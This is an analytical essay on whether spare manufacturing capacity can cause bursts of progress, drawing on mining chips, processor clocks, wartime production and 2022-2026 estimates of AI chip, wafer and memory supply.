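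Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the same method to three other uses of specialised chips. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast as the slowest chip in the sample, and 34 times as energy-efficient, as they moved from the 180 nm node to nodes as new as 28 nm. The specialisation return of the best ones was below 1, which means their designers made slightly worse use of the available transistors than the designers of the oldest chip. Graphics chips drew frames 13 to 16 times as fast after moving from 65 to 16 nm, with a specialisation return of only 1.0 to 1.6. Better design contributed more to image recognition by neural networks on FPGAs. Speed on one network, AlexNet, rose about 24-fold even though all the chips used one of two neighbouring nodes, and better design accounted for a factor of up to 6.

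In a summary for the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed the difference to how mature each task was. Mining runs one unchanging function as often as possible, so there are only a few sensible ways to lay it out in silicon, and designers soon find them. Deep learning was younger, and researchers were still discovering algorithms that needed fewer operations. They also noted the paradox that stable, repetitive tasks are the easiest to build dedicated chips for, but the same traits make designers run out of improvements soonest.

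The "wall" in their title is the performance they expect once transistors stop improving. For mining ASICs, they projected a further 1.4-fold to 5-fold gain in energy efficiency, up to 82 billion hashes per joule. The S23 Hydro uses 9.7 joules per trillion hashes, or 103 billion hashes per joule, so it has already passed that limit. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had assumed, based on an industry roadmap, that 5 nm would be the last node, but foundries have since gone further. The projected limit is also more than three times as high if energy efficiency rises in proportion to the chip's physical quality as it is if efficiency rises with the logarithm of that quality.

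The study is also limited as a guide to AI chips. Its evidence on neural networks covers only two image-recognition networks, run on FPGAs at the 28 and 20 nm nodes, over about four years. It doesn't cover the large processors that now train language models, whose speed depends heavily on memory and on the links between dies. Fuchs and Wentzlaff named package-level integration as one way past the wall, and AI chip designers have since combined dies and stacked memory in a single package. The study's method should apply to newer AI chips better than its numbers do, since anyone can ask how much of each chip's gain comes from its transistors.

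### Clock speeds before the heat limit

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it takes per second. Etiemble (2022) reports in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* that clock frequency rose 200-fold between Intel's 386 in 1986 and its Pentium 4 in 2003. Had that growth of 37 per cent a year continued from about 3 gigahertz in 2003, processors would have passed 1,000 gigahertz by 2022, but the fastest that year ran at 5 to 6 gigahertz.

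Part of the rise was ordinary process progress. Under a set of rules known as Dennard scaling, after the engineer Robert Dennard, each new process generation multiplies a transistor's length, voltage and capacitance (the charge it must move per volt) by about 0.7. Signals then need only 0.7 times as long to get through, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and the clock frequency:

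*power per transistor: 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5*

The transistor also takes up half the area, so engineers could fit twice as many into the same space and run them 40 per cent faster without the chip giving off more heat per square millimetre.

But Dennard scaling explains only part of the 200-fold rise. Etiemble reports that the length of a transistor's channel, the path the current crosses, shrank by a factor of 11 over the same 17 years. If delay shrinks in proportion to length, finer transistors made clocks 11 times as fast, and other causes contributed a further factor of about 18. On a logarithmic scale, finer transistors account for 45 per cent of the rise and other causes for the rest. This split is rough, because transistor speed need not follow channel length exactly.

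Much of the remainder probably came from longer pipelines. A pipelined processor works like an assembly line. It splits each instruction into stages and starts the next instruction before the previous one has finished. With more stages, each stage has less to do and the clock can tick faster, but a single instruction needs more ticks. Schirmer (2018), in *Parallel Architecture Hardware and General Purpose Operating System Co-design*, therefore divides clock frequency by the number of pipeline stages to see how quickly processors complete an operation. He counts pipelining among several improvements that can each multiply performance only by a fixed ratio. One reason for this limit is that an instruction often has to wait for the result of the one before it, and the wait lasts more ticks in a longer pipeline.

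Intel ran its own leading factories, so unlike the mining companies, it had no better process to move up to. But its early processors did so much work in each clock tick that they ran slower than their transistors allowed. In that sense they had process slack, which was finite because the work in a tick can only be divided so far. So perhaps half of the rise in clock speeds came from slack, compared with nearly all of the miners' improvement beyond the general pace of chips.

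Clock speeds stopped rising before this slack ran out. Under Dennard's rules, heat per square millimetre stays constant only if clocks speed up no faster than transistors do. Running clocks 18 times faster on top of that would, other things equal, produce 18 times as much heat per square millimetre. Engineers offset some of this increase, but power density still rose with each generation.

Then the voltage stopped falling. A transistor needs a certain minimum voltage to switch reliably between on and off, and a small current leaks through even when it is off. From the 90 nm node onwards, Etiemble writes, leakage became a serious drain on power. With the voltage fixed, the calculation for each new generation changes:

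*power per transistor: 0.7 × 1² × 1.4 ≈ 1*

With every generation, a transistor now takes up half the area but uses the same power, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. According to lecture slides from UC Santa Cruz (2019), power increased until it reached the limits of cooling. Schirmer writes that clock frequencies stagnated from about 2003 and that chips reached the heat limit in about 2005.

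Etiemble thinks the 5 nm transistors of 2022 could have run at tens of gigahertz. Processors therefore again run far slower than their transistors allow, but designers can't close the gap without a better way to remove heat. Measuring slack by transistor speed alone would wrongly predict a burst of progress.

Transistor counts kept growing, and engineers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. Intel stopped developing single-core processors in 2004. As a rule of thumb, a core's performance grows with the square root of its area, while its power use grows in proportion to its area. Four small cores can therefore do twice the work of one large core with the same total area and power use, but only if programmers can divide the work among them. Programmers did not have to do this to benefit from faster clocks.

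### Hard disks: a similar burst without spare capacity

A similar burst can occur in an industry without spare capacity. For several years around 2000, hard-disk makers roughly doubled the amount of data they could store per square inch every year, much faster than before, largely because of a new kind of read head. In 1988, Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg had independently discovered giant magnetoresistance, an effect in which a magnetic field strongly changes the electrical resistance of a stack of very thin metal layers. IBM began selling drives with heads based on this effect in 1997. The new heads could detect weaker fields, so manufacturers could make each magnetic spot on the disk smaller.

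In 1988, nobody could have calculated how much density the effect would add, and engineers still had to turn a laboratory finding into a part that factories could make by the million. So although physicists had known about the effect for nine years, it was less clearly a case of slack than mining chips were. In 2013, anyone could have estimated how far mining chips still had to go by counting the generations between ASICMiner's 130 nm chip and the 28 nm graphics chips that AMD was already selling when it came out.

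## Do technologies outside computing show the same kind of burst?

Bursts from spare capacity also happen outside computing, but clear examples are hard to find. Racing cars suddenly became much faster in the 1960s, when their builders could finally get jet engines. American shipyards and aircraft plants multiplied their output during the Second World War by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy. However, one broad search for technologies that caught up quickly after a pause found no good example.

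### The search for catch-up after a pause

Jeffrey Heninger looked for such bursts in other technologies in a 2023 study for AI Impacts. He assumed that many technologies depend on one important input, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures, and that the input can keep improving while the technology does not. He also counted a society's general industrial capacity as an input. He looked for cases where a clear trend paused for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and the technology then grew fast enough to return to the old trend because the input had improved during the pause.

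Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from two datasets. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own Discontinuous Progress Investigation has 21 case studies, mostly of record performances. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed again.

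He answered "No" to the question of whether other technologies show an overhang. Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and many showed a pause followed by growth at the same speed or slower. Sudden jumps were uncommon and more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause.

The closest case was the land speed record, the fastest that anyone has driven over a kilometre or a mile. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, with no new record until 1947 and no significant progress until 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, reached slightly below the level implied by the 1920 to 1940 trend, and stalled again.

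Industry turned to war production in 1939, but engine development continued, and engineers built the first jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the land speed record for the first time.

This is process slack, as with mining chips, because the car builders used an engine that others had paid to develop. Heninger considers this a weaker example because the fast growth did not last, but a burst that closes a fixed gap should not last. He also points out that breaking the record had little economic value and that even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. If more money had been at stake, somebody might have built a jet car earlier, and the record would have risen more smoothly.

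### Why most of the other cases do not count

The graph of optical fibre performance most closely resembles the pattern Heninger was looking for. Performance, measured as the amount of data carried multiplied by the distance, followed a clear trend, paused, and then quickly returned to the trend. The pause came because the fourth generation of fibre needed three significant design changes at once, while most generations needed only one, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Heninger excludes optical fibre and particle accelerators, which also went through a succession of designs, because no outside event caused their pauses. Both are also poor examples of spare capacity, since engineers still had to invent what the next generation needed.

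Prohibition looked like a better test. The United States banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved at home and producers in other countries kept working. If slack had built up, drinks should have become much cheaper to make soon after the ban ended. Heninger could not find production costs from before and after the ban, partly because officials had changed how they reported economic data. He did find estimates that people drank less after Prohibition than before it. This makes a large fall in costs less likely, but the evidence is weak because legal sales resumed during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend.

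Heninger's last case is the expected effect of loosening nuclear safety rules in the United States. The cost of building nuclear power stations there fell in the 1960s, then rose steeply as safety regulation increased. Advocates of looser rules hope for a tenfold fall, back to the costs of the 1960s. None of them expects the millionfold fall that would follow from extending the old trend to the present. But Heninger fitted that trend to only four years of data, 1963 to 1966, and no overhang could make a power station cheaper than its concrete and steel. One reader replied that the industry does have an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The reader expected growth to be slow at first if the rules changed, since the industry would have to rebuild its workforce and suppliers before it could use those designs.

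### What the search could have missed

Most of the several hundred graphs could not have shown the pattern. The relevant cases are technologies that an outside event stopped while their inputs kept improving, and Heninger discusses only a few. One of them, the land speed record, did show a partial catch-up. His result is therefore some evidence against a burst after a pause in AI development, but it rests on very few cases. He also doubts that such a burst would occur for reasons specific to an AI pause.

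It is even weaker evidence about spare capacity in general, because a burst can happen without a pause before it. Bitcoin-mining chips had no such pause, so a search for a flat stretch followed by a return to the old trend would have missed their burst. A search for spare capacity would instead look for products made with an old process while a better one was on sale, and check what happened when their makers switched. A reader of Heninger's post similarly proposed studying inputs that suddenly became cheap when an important patent expired.

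Another reader proposed warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the building of new battleships, and the treaty system broke down in 1936. In the meantime, aircraft and the techniques for flying them from ships improved a great deal. The reader calculated that the US carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during World War II, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one. The total tonnage of the US navy grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

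Heninger found tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. A naval-history blogger then persuaded him not to trust the figures. They mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no dataset for the period was accurate to within a factor of two.

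Better data might not settle the question, because a navy's size depends mostly on how much of its income a country decides to spend on it. The blogger argued that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, and that without the war it would not have had more than thirty large ones in 1945, even if nobody had signed a treaty. So the fleet's growth is probably weak evidence about catching up after a pause, though it does show how much a country can build when it takes resources from everything else.

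### Where wartime output came from

War production is the clearest case of volume slack outside computing. US government purchases rose from 9 per cent of national output at the start of the war to 44 per cent in 1945, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023). In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft over the course of the war, and two leading economists estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. The country built about twice that number in 1944 alone.

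The economy was close to full employment by the end of 1941, so hiring the unemployed could no longer add much to military production. In early 1942, the government stopped civilian car production, and car makers turned to military work. But economists have studied merchant ships and aircraft most closely, and in both industries much of the growth came from new yards and factories. These two cases therefore combine volume slack, mainly in labour and materials, with rapid construction.

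Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 Liberty ships, a type of standard cargo vessel, in about four years. Output per worker rose by an average of 40 per cent a year for three years. Economists long treated this as the best evidence for learning by doing, the idea that producers become more efficient simply by gaining experience. Rapping estimated in 1965 that each doubling of the number of ships a yard had built raised its output by 11 to 34 per cent, with the same labour and number of building berths.

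Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to check what else had changed. He concentrated on Calship, a Los Angeles yard that built 336 Liberty ships. The first ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour, and the last, in May 1944, took 48 days and 475,000 hours.

Rapping had measured a yard's capital by its number of berths, which hardly changed. Thompson found that the first two rounds of spending at Calship, which paid for 14 berths and their supporting facilities, made up only a third of total investment. The rest went largely on equipment such as larger cranes, welding gear and buildings for assembling parts of ships. Most of this investment came while the yard's output was rising, so anyone who left it out would credit its effect to experience. Thompson also shows that the main additions followed unexpected increases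 in the government's orders, which is evidence against the idea that managers made them because building ships had taught them what they needed.

He also found that Calship laid its first keel while much of the yard was still under construction. Perhaps half of the programme's productivity growth reflects how inefficiently yards built their first dozen or so ships. Faster work also reduced quality. More than 10 per cent of Liberty ships developed fractures, some of them disastrous, and the ships built with the least labour were more likely to crack.

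In 1997, Thompson concluded that almost nothing was left for learning by doing to explain. He was more cautious in the abstract of the published version (Thompson, 2001), where he wrote that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on capital. The safer conclusion is that new equipment explains a large part of the growth in output per worker and learning contributed less than economists had believed.

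The number of berths seemed to fix a limit on a shipyard's output, but the yards raised that limit by greatly shortening the time each ship occupied a berth. Builders began to weld large sections elsewhere in the yard and lift them onto the hull by crane. The Oregon yard, which had 11 berths at its peak, took 253 days to build its first Liberty ship and 25 to build its last.

In the aircraft industry, most of the extra output came from more labour and more factory space, at least when output means the number of aircraft. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft produced grew about 3.5-fold. In natural logarithms:

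*ln(3.5) = ln(2.5) + ln(1.4), or 1.25 ≈ 0.92 + 0.34*

So added labour and space account for almost three-quarters of the growth, and higher productivity for the rest. But aircraft also became much larger. Ilzetzki estimates that productivity measured by weight rose by roughly 250 per cent, so by that measure it contributed at least as much as the added inputs.

### Productivity in the busiest aircraft plants

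If AI chip makers run out of wafers to take from other customers, they might get more out of each one. Ilzetzki's study is the best evidence that producers under such pressure become more productive. He used monthly reports to the US Army Air Forces from 61 plants, which built 83 models of aircraft on 204 production lines. The reports record the hours of labour spent on the last aircraft each line delivered that month, the floor space in use and the number of people working each shift.

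A simple comparison of orders with productivity would be misleading, because the government preferred plants it expected to deliver quickly. The lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier. In *Discussion*, a comment on an early version of the study, Chodorow-Reich (2021) notes that causality in this area runs in all directions.

Ilzetzki needed changes in demand that were unrelated to how well a particular plant worked. He divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports, and predicted each line's monthly output from that month's output at all the other plants making the same type. Military strategy drove most of the shifts between types. In August 1943, for example, the United States sent 376 bombers to attack Schweinfurt in Germany without fighter escorts and lost 60 of them. The raid strengthened the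 case for building more fighters, regardless of which plants made them.

When demand for a line's aircraft rose by 1 per cent, the line's productivity rose by about a third of a per cent within a year, whether measured as output per hour or as total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Ilzetzki could not fully separate the effect of higher demand from the effect of experience, because a line's current and past output tend to rise together.

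For the same increase in demand, output per hour rose 60 per cent more in plants that had been using their equipment most intensively at the beginning of the war than in other plants, and total factor productivity rose about twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". An earlier version, *Government purchases and plant level productivity*, draws a sharper contrast, in which plants with slack responded to new orders by using more of their capacity while constrained plants became more productive. The version in the *American Economic Review*, Ilzetzki (2024), also reports that the gains were concentrated in the more constrained plants.

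Ilzetzki could not randomly assign plants to be busy or idle, so some other difference between them might explain the result. The busiest plants were older, for instance, but the gap in productivity gains widened slightly when he adjusted for age.

This is evidence that progress can continue at a capacity limit. A plant has little reason to reorganise its work while it can easily add a shift, but once it is at capacity it has to find another way to fill its orders. The constrained plants sent more work to outside suppliers and made more effort to reduce absenteeism. Those with large wartime output also patented more in the following decade, so some of the gains may have outlasted the war.

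But the plants were not running at full capacity, which Ilzetzki defined as running day and night with as many workers on every shift as on the busiest one. By that measure, the median plant peaked at 52 per cent at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 per cent in normal times. A chip fab with enough orders already runs day and night, so it has no spare shifts to add.

The aircraft makers also had a lot of process slack. Before the war, they built aircraft almost by hand, to each customer's specifications. Car makers had used mass production for decades, but aircraft managers insisted that it could not work for something with hundreds of thousands of parts. Once orders were large enough to justify the cost, aircraft makers standardised their designs and moved to production lines, partly with the help of managers from the car industry. Much of what they learned under pressure was therefore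 how to use existing methods. A manufacturer that already uses the best methods would have to invent new ones to improve its process.

Even if chip makers responded as strongly as the aircraft plants did, growth would still slow a great deal. Suppose labour and factory capacity can grow by only 10 per cent a year, the rate assumed for total wafer capacity in the earlier worked example. If every 1 per cent of extra output brings a third of a per cent of extra productivity, output can grow by a factor of:

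*1.10^(1 ÷ (1 − 1/3)) = 1.10^1.5 ≈ 1.15 a year*

With the stronger response of the busiest plants, the factor rises to about 1.19. Learning under pressure would then raise growth from 10 per cent a year to between 15 and 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent while AI firms could still take wafers from other customers. These figures are rough because Ilzetzki compared plants with one another, so his estimates leave out any gains common to all of them.

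German aircraft production also grew more gradually than historians usually say. Scherner and Streb studied the annual audits of six firms and found continuous growth, not the sudden "armament miracle" usually credited to Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942. They attribute the growth to learning by doing and added capital. The important policy changes came before the war. In 1937 the government introduced fixed-price contracts, which let a firm keep what it saved by cutting costs, and in 1938 it told aircraft makers to concentrate on a few types.

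The American aircraft boom ended because the armed forces needed fewer planes. In 1944, each quarterly production schedule was smaller than the one before, partly because combat losses had been lower than expected, and by 1948 government purchases had fallen to 16 per cent of national output. Nobody therefore knows how fast the plants could have grown if demand had kept rising after they had used up the available workers, materials and car-industry methods.

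## How much of the growth in AI computing came from capacity taken from other products?

AI chip makers, like wartime aircraft plants, have grown by taking over capacity that others had used and by getting more out of each unit. By a rough calculation, AI's rising share of the world's advanced wafers accounted for a third to a half of the growth in AI computing power since 2022. Better chips accounted for about as much, and new wafer capacity for the small remainder. Firms had to build packaging capacity for AI, however, because hardly anyone else was using it.

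### Growth since 2022

Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' reports and other disclosures to estimate how many AI chips the main designers sell. Because the chips differ so much, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts them into H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic counts as two. Peak speed doesn't account for memory or networking, so the unit measures the most the chips could do.

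Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025 and found that the computing power sold grew 3.3-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months.

That average combines a surge with a slower period. Epoch AI later estimated that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led the boom that followed ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onwards. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia reports sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

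By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was three times as many as a year earlier. If chips take about three months to install, about 16 million were running.

### Did AI computing grow a thousandfold?

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in his newsletter Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argued that there was a hardware overhang. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. One result, he wrote, was that the world's supply of AI computing had grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022.

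This is probably several times too high. Newman also gives a doubling time of seven months, the same as Epoch AI's. From January 2022 to his post in May 2026, that implies:

*2^(52.5 ÷ 7) ≈ 180-fold*

Even at the fast end of Epoch AI's confidence interval, the increase would be about 480-fold. A thousandfold increase would need growth of 4.8-fold a year.

The larger number may come from a chart of cumulative sales. The first entry in Epoch AI's data is 46,554 H100-equivalents, for the A100 chips that Nvidia sold in February and March 2022, and the data leaves out every chip sold before then. Dividing the 20 million of late 2025 by this first entry gives a factor of 430, and if the stock kept tripling every year, the factor would have reached about 650 by May 2026. Much of that rise appears only because the count starts near zero. If buyers already owned even one year's worth of chips at the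 sales rate of spring 2022, the true stock grew about 70-fold by the end of 2025 and a little over 100-fold by May 2026.

Newman's argument does not depend on the exact factor, since a hundredfold increase in four years is still extraordinary. But a reader who extended a thousandfold trend would forecast growth nearly 50% faster than the data show.

### Better chips or more chips?

Adding up Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of each year shows how the two have contributed:

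| Third quarter of | AI chips sold | H100-equivalents sold | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 660,000 | 394,000 | 0.60 |
| 2024 | 2,254,000 | 1,361,000 | 0.60 |
| 2025 | 2,702,000 | 3,892,000 | 1.44 |

From 2023 to 2024, the average chip hardly improved, and nearly all the growth in computing power came from selling more chips. The 2024 row includes about 630,000 chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which the data do not cover before that year, but sales by Nvidia and Google alone grew 2.5-fold. From 2024 to 2025, the number of chips sold rose by only a fifth, while computing power per chip rose 2.4-fold, mainly because Nvidia's customers switched to Blackwell.

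Over the three years, computing power per chip grew about 1.6-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same rate for the chips in leading AI supercomputers, and found that the number of chips per machine also grew 1.6-fold a year. Growth in chips per machine is a poor measure of growth in chip production, because one company can build a bigger machine by buying a larger share of the world's AI chips.

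Counting chips also flatters the improvement in quality, since each Blackwell GPU contains two large dies. Nvidia's figures allow a correction. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, the computing power it sold grew 32-fold. The number of GPUs grew 4.7-fold, but the number of dies grew 8.7-fold. If the dies were all about the same size, each one became 3.7 times as powerful:

*ln(32) = ln(8.7) + ln(3.7), or 3.47 ≈ 2.16 + 1.31*

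More silicon accounts for about 62 per cent of the growth in Nvidia's AI computing, and better silicon for 38 per cent. If we count GPUs instead of dies, the increase in number accounts for only 44 per cent.

### How much came from a larger share of wafers?

The extra silicon could have come from new fabs or from wafers that would otherwise have gone to other products. Nobody appears to have published AI's share of advanced wafers for every year since 2022, so the split needs other figures. TSMC expects wafer demand for AI accelerators to rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 1.82-fold a year. Dean's estimate for the growth of TSMC's N5 and N3 lines is about 15 per cent a year. Combining these with Epoch AI's 3.3-fold growth in computing power gives:

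| Source of growth | Growth per year | Part of total growth (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power per wafer | 1.81-fold | 50% |
| AI's larger share of wafers | 1.58-fold | 38% |
| More wafers in total | 1.15-fold | 12% |

With Nvidia's die counts instead of TSMC's figure, the larger share accounts for half of the growth. But the table leaves out idle capacity. If use of the lines rose over the four years from 70 per cent, the low point in the reports that Dean cites, to 100 per cent, about seven percentage points of the growth came from idle lines rather than from other customers.

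These figures cover slightly different periods, and TSMC's includes a forecast for 2026, so the result is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Only a large error would change which of the two sources of silicon is larger, because AI's wafer use has grown by about 80 per cent a year, far faster than any estimate of growth in established advanced capacity.

### Where the spare capacity was in 2025

Epoch AI compared supply with use for each component and found that four designers used over 90 per cent of packaging and HBM but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic.

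Epoch AI estimated the supply of advanced logic by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3 to 5 nm nodes by estimated wafer prices, then scaling up the result because TSMC has roughly 90 per cent of the market. This gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for chips sold in 2025. It counted wafers produced from about September 2024 to August 2025 to allow for the 16-week lag between fabrication and shipment. For packaging, it used industry estimates of monthly capacity to get a total of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It measured HBM in dollars, starting from the memory maker Micron's estimates that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

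To estimate how much silicon, memory and packaging went into AI chips, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips each company sold by the amount of each in a chip. It adjusted for dies that fail and for the inventory that Nvidia and AMD had built up. It then ran a simulation that drew every uncertain quantity many times from a plausible range, and reported the median result.

Many of the inputs are guesses. Designers do not publish how many of their dies work, and Epoch AI left out any stocks held by Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use slightly. But AI's use of logic would have to be more than seven times the estimate to match its use of packaging and HBM, so the gap between them is much more reliable than the 12 per cent figure itself.

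Nearly all the volume that could still be taken from other products was therefore in logic. The four designers used 12 per cent of advanced wafers, or about 400,000 a year. They could have doubled that by taking about one in seven of the advanced wafers then going to other customers, if packaging and HBM had kept up.

Packaging capacity had to grow through construction, because AI chips already used almost all of it and taking a larger share could add very little. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* includes a table of estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley, which puts the number of CoWoS wafers at 117,000 in 2023, 370,000 in 2024, 670,000 in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. The number therefore grew 3.2-fold in the first year, with estimated growth of 1.8-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

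### AI's share of the N3 lines in 2026

A year later, logic capacity looks much tighter. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (March 2026), Chiam, Xie and Wang described a SemiAnalysis model that estimates AI's share of TSMC's N3 output at just under 60 per cent in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They called N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, if not the biggest, and thought the packaging shortage was easing.

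This is consistent with Epoch AI's 12 per cent, which covers 2025 and all nodes from 3 to 5 nm, including the large N5 family on which TSMC made most AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis looked only at N3, at a time when Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving their main AI chips to it. It also counted the central processors and networking chips that go into AI servers, whereas Epoch AI counted only the AI chips of four designers.

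The two can be roughly compared by working out AI's share of all advanced wafers. In SemiAnalysis's model, phones use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and all non-AI products together use just over 40 per cent of N3 wafers. Total N3 output must therefore be at least 1.07 million wafers, of which AI takes at least 630,000. If AI firms also still use about 400,000 wafers on the older nodes, and total advanced capacity has grown 10 per cent since 2025, AI's share of all advanced wafers is about 28 per cent. The growth rates in the table above imply 19 per cent. Some of the difference is due to the processors and networking chips. On either figure, AI's share has risen by at least half in a year, but most advanced wafers still go to other products.

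The 86 per cent figure for 2027 also overstates how much capacity AI firms will have taken from phone makers. Phone makers had already planned to move many of their processors to the newer N2 node, so the N3 capacity they free up would have been available anyway, though Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is speeding up that move.

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of this kind and has a commercial interest in predicting a dramatic shortage. Some outside evidence supports its forecast. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in April 2026 that TSMC's fabs for chips of 5 nm and below were running at full capacity, and that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, had called supply "very tight". The article doesn't show whose chips are filling that capacity. It also quotes Chiam, so it is not wholly independent.

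Sales of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, fit the model too. Google's newer TPUs use N3. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. For the same quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates almost as many TPUs but the computing power of only 0.8 million H100s. Google's suppliers could hardly have switched to the newer chips without a large allocation of N3 wafers, though we can't tell from these figures how large it was.

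TSMC has reasons to favour AI customers when it divides up N3 wafers. Their chips are larger and need more complicated packaging, so each order brings in more money. AI companies have also committed to buying computing power for years ahead. Chiam and colleagues contrast this demand with the phone and PC markets, which have little room to grow.

### Turning phone wafers into AI chips

Chiam and colleagues worked out what would happen if TSMC gave some of the phone makers' N3 wafers to AI firms. Moving 5 per cent of the 437,000 wafers would allow about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. In a more extreme case, TSMC would move a quarter:

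*437,000 × 0.25 ≈ 109,000 wafers, enough for about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPUs*

Nvidia sold nearly 900,000 Blackwell GPUs in the third quarter of 2025. Taking a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers for a year would give Nvidia fewer extra GPUs than that.

The figure for Rubin may be too low, however. It implies only about six GPUs per wafer, but a wafer with sixty good dies would supply thirty, since each GPU uses two dies. Some of the wafers may have to go to the processors and network switches that Nvidia sells with Rubin, which also use N3, and some dies will fail. Together, these seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. At twenty GPUs per wafer, the same wafers would supply 2.2 million GPUs.

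The wafers are useful only with enough packaging and memory. Packaging is easier to find than memory, because TSMC has sent some CoWoS work to outside firms before, and Google and Amazon have begun to use a rival method from Intel for some of their chips. But each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 700,000 of them would need about 5 per cent as much as the industry's total HBM demand for 2026. The Economist reported that all three large HBM producers had sold most of the year's supply.

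### Why HBM costs more than its share of memory

When a memory maker converts a line from ordinary DRAM to HBM, each bit takes about three times the wafer area, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio could rise to nearly four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. The 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Rubin GPU therefore displace 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 70 to 95 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

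Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 per cent of the DRAM bits the world wants in 2026. At three times the area per bit, its share of wafers is:

*(0.09 × 3) ÷ (0.09 × 3 + 0.91) ≈ 23%*

At four times the area, it would be 28 per cent. AI's full share of memory production is higher, because AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's Rubin servers have 1,536 gigabytes of it for each central processor, three times as much as the previous generation. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of all DRAM manufacturing capacity in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. If that is right, AI is much closer to using all memory capacity than all logic capacity. At 69 per cent, taking all the remaining DRAM capacity would increase AI's supply by less than half.

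A fall in consumer demand would also add less HBM than the ordinary memory it frees, because a wafer used for HBM yields only a third or a quarter as many bits. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell by a quarter, they would free 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, equal to nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand. If producers used the same wafers for HBM, they would meet only 20 to 27 per cent of that demand. If sales fell by 10 per cent, the extra HBM would meet about a tenth of demand.

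Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to earn them much better margins, so they converted lines to make it. This made ordinary DRAM scarce, its price soared, and by early 2026 its margins had roughly caught up with those on HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues expect that AI firms will have to pay more than current contract prices for additional wafers, probably from the 2027 negotiations onwards. So each additional piece of spare capacity costs more than the last. By May 2026, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

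### What phone and PC makers have paid

Other chip buyers have felt the shortage mainly through memory prices. Newman wrote in May 2026 that the shortage was already making laptops and phones more expensive. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed their 2026 orders expecting phone sales to grow by a few per cent. By March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that the industry would instead plan for a fall of a little over 10 per cent, because more expensive memory was raising phone prices. They expected total unit sales of consumer devices to fall by 10 to 15 per cent.

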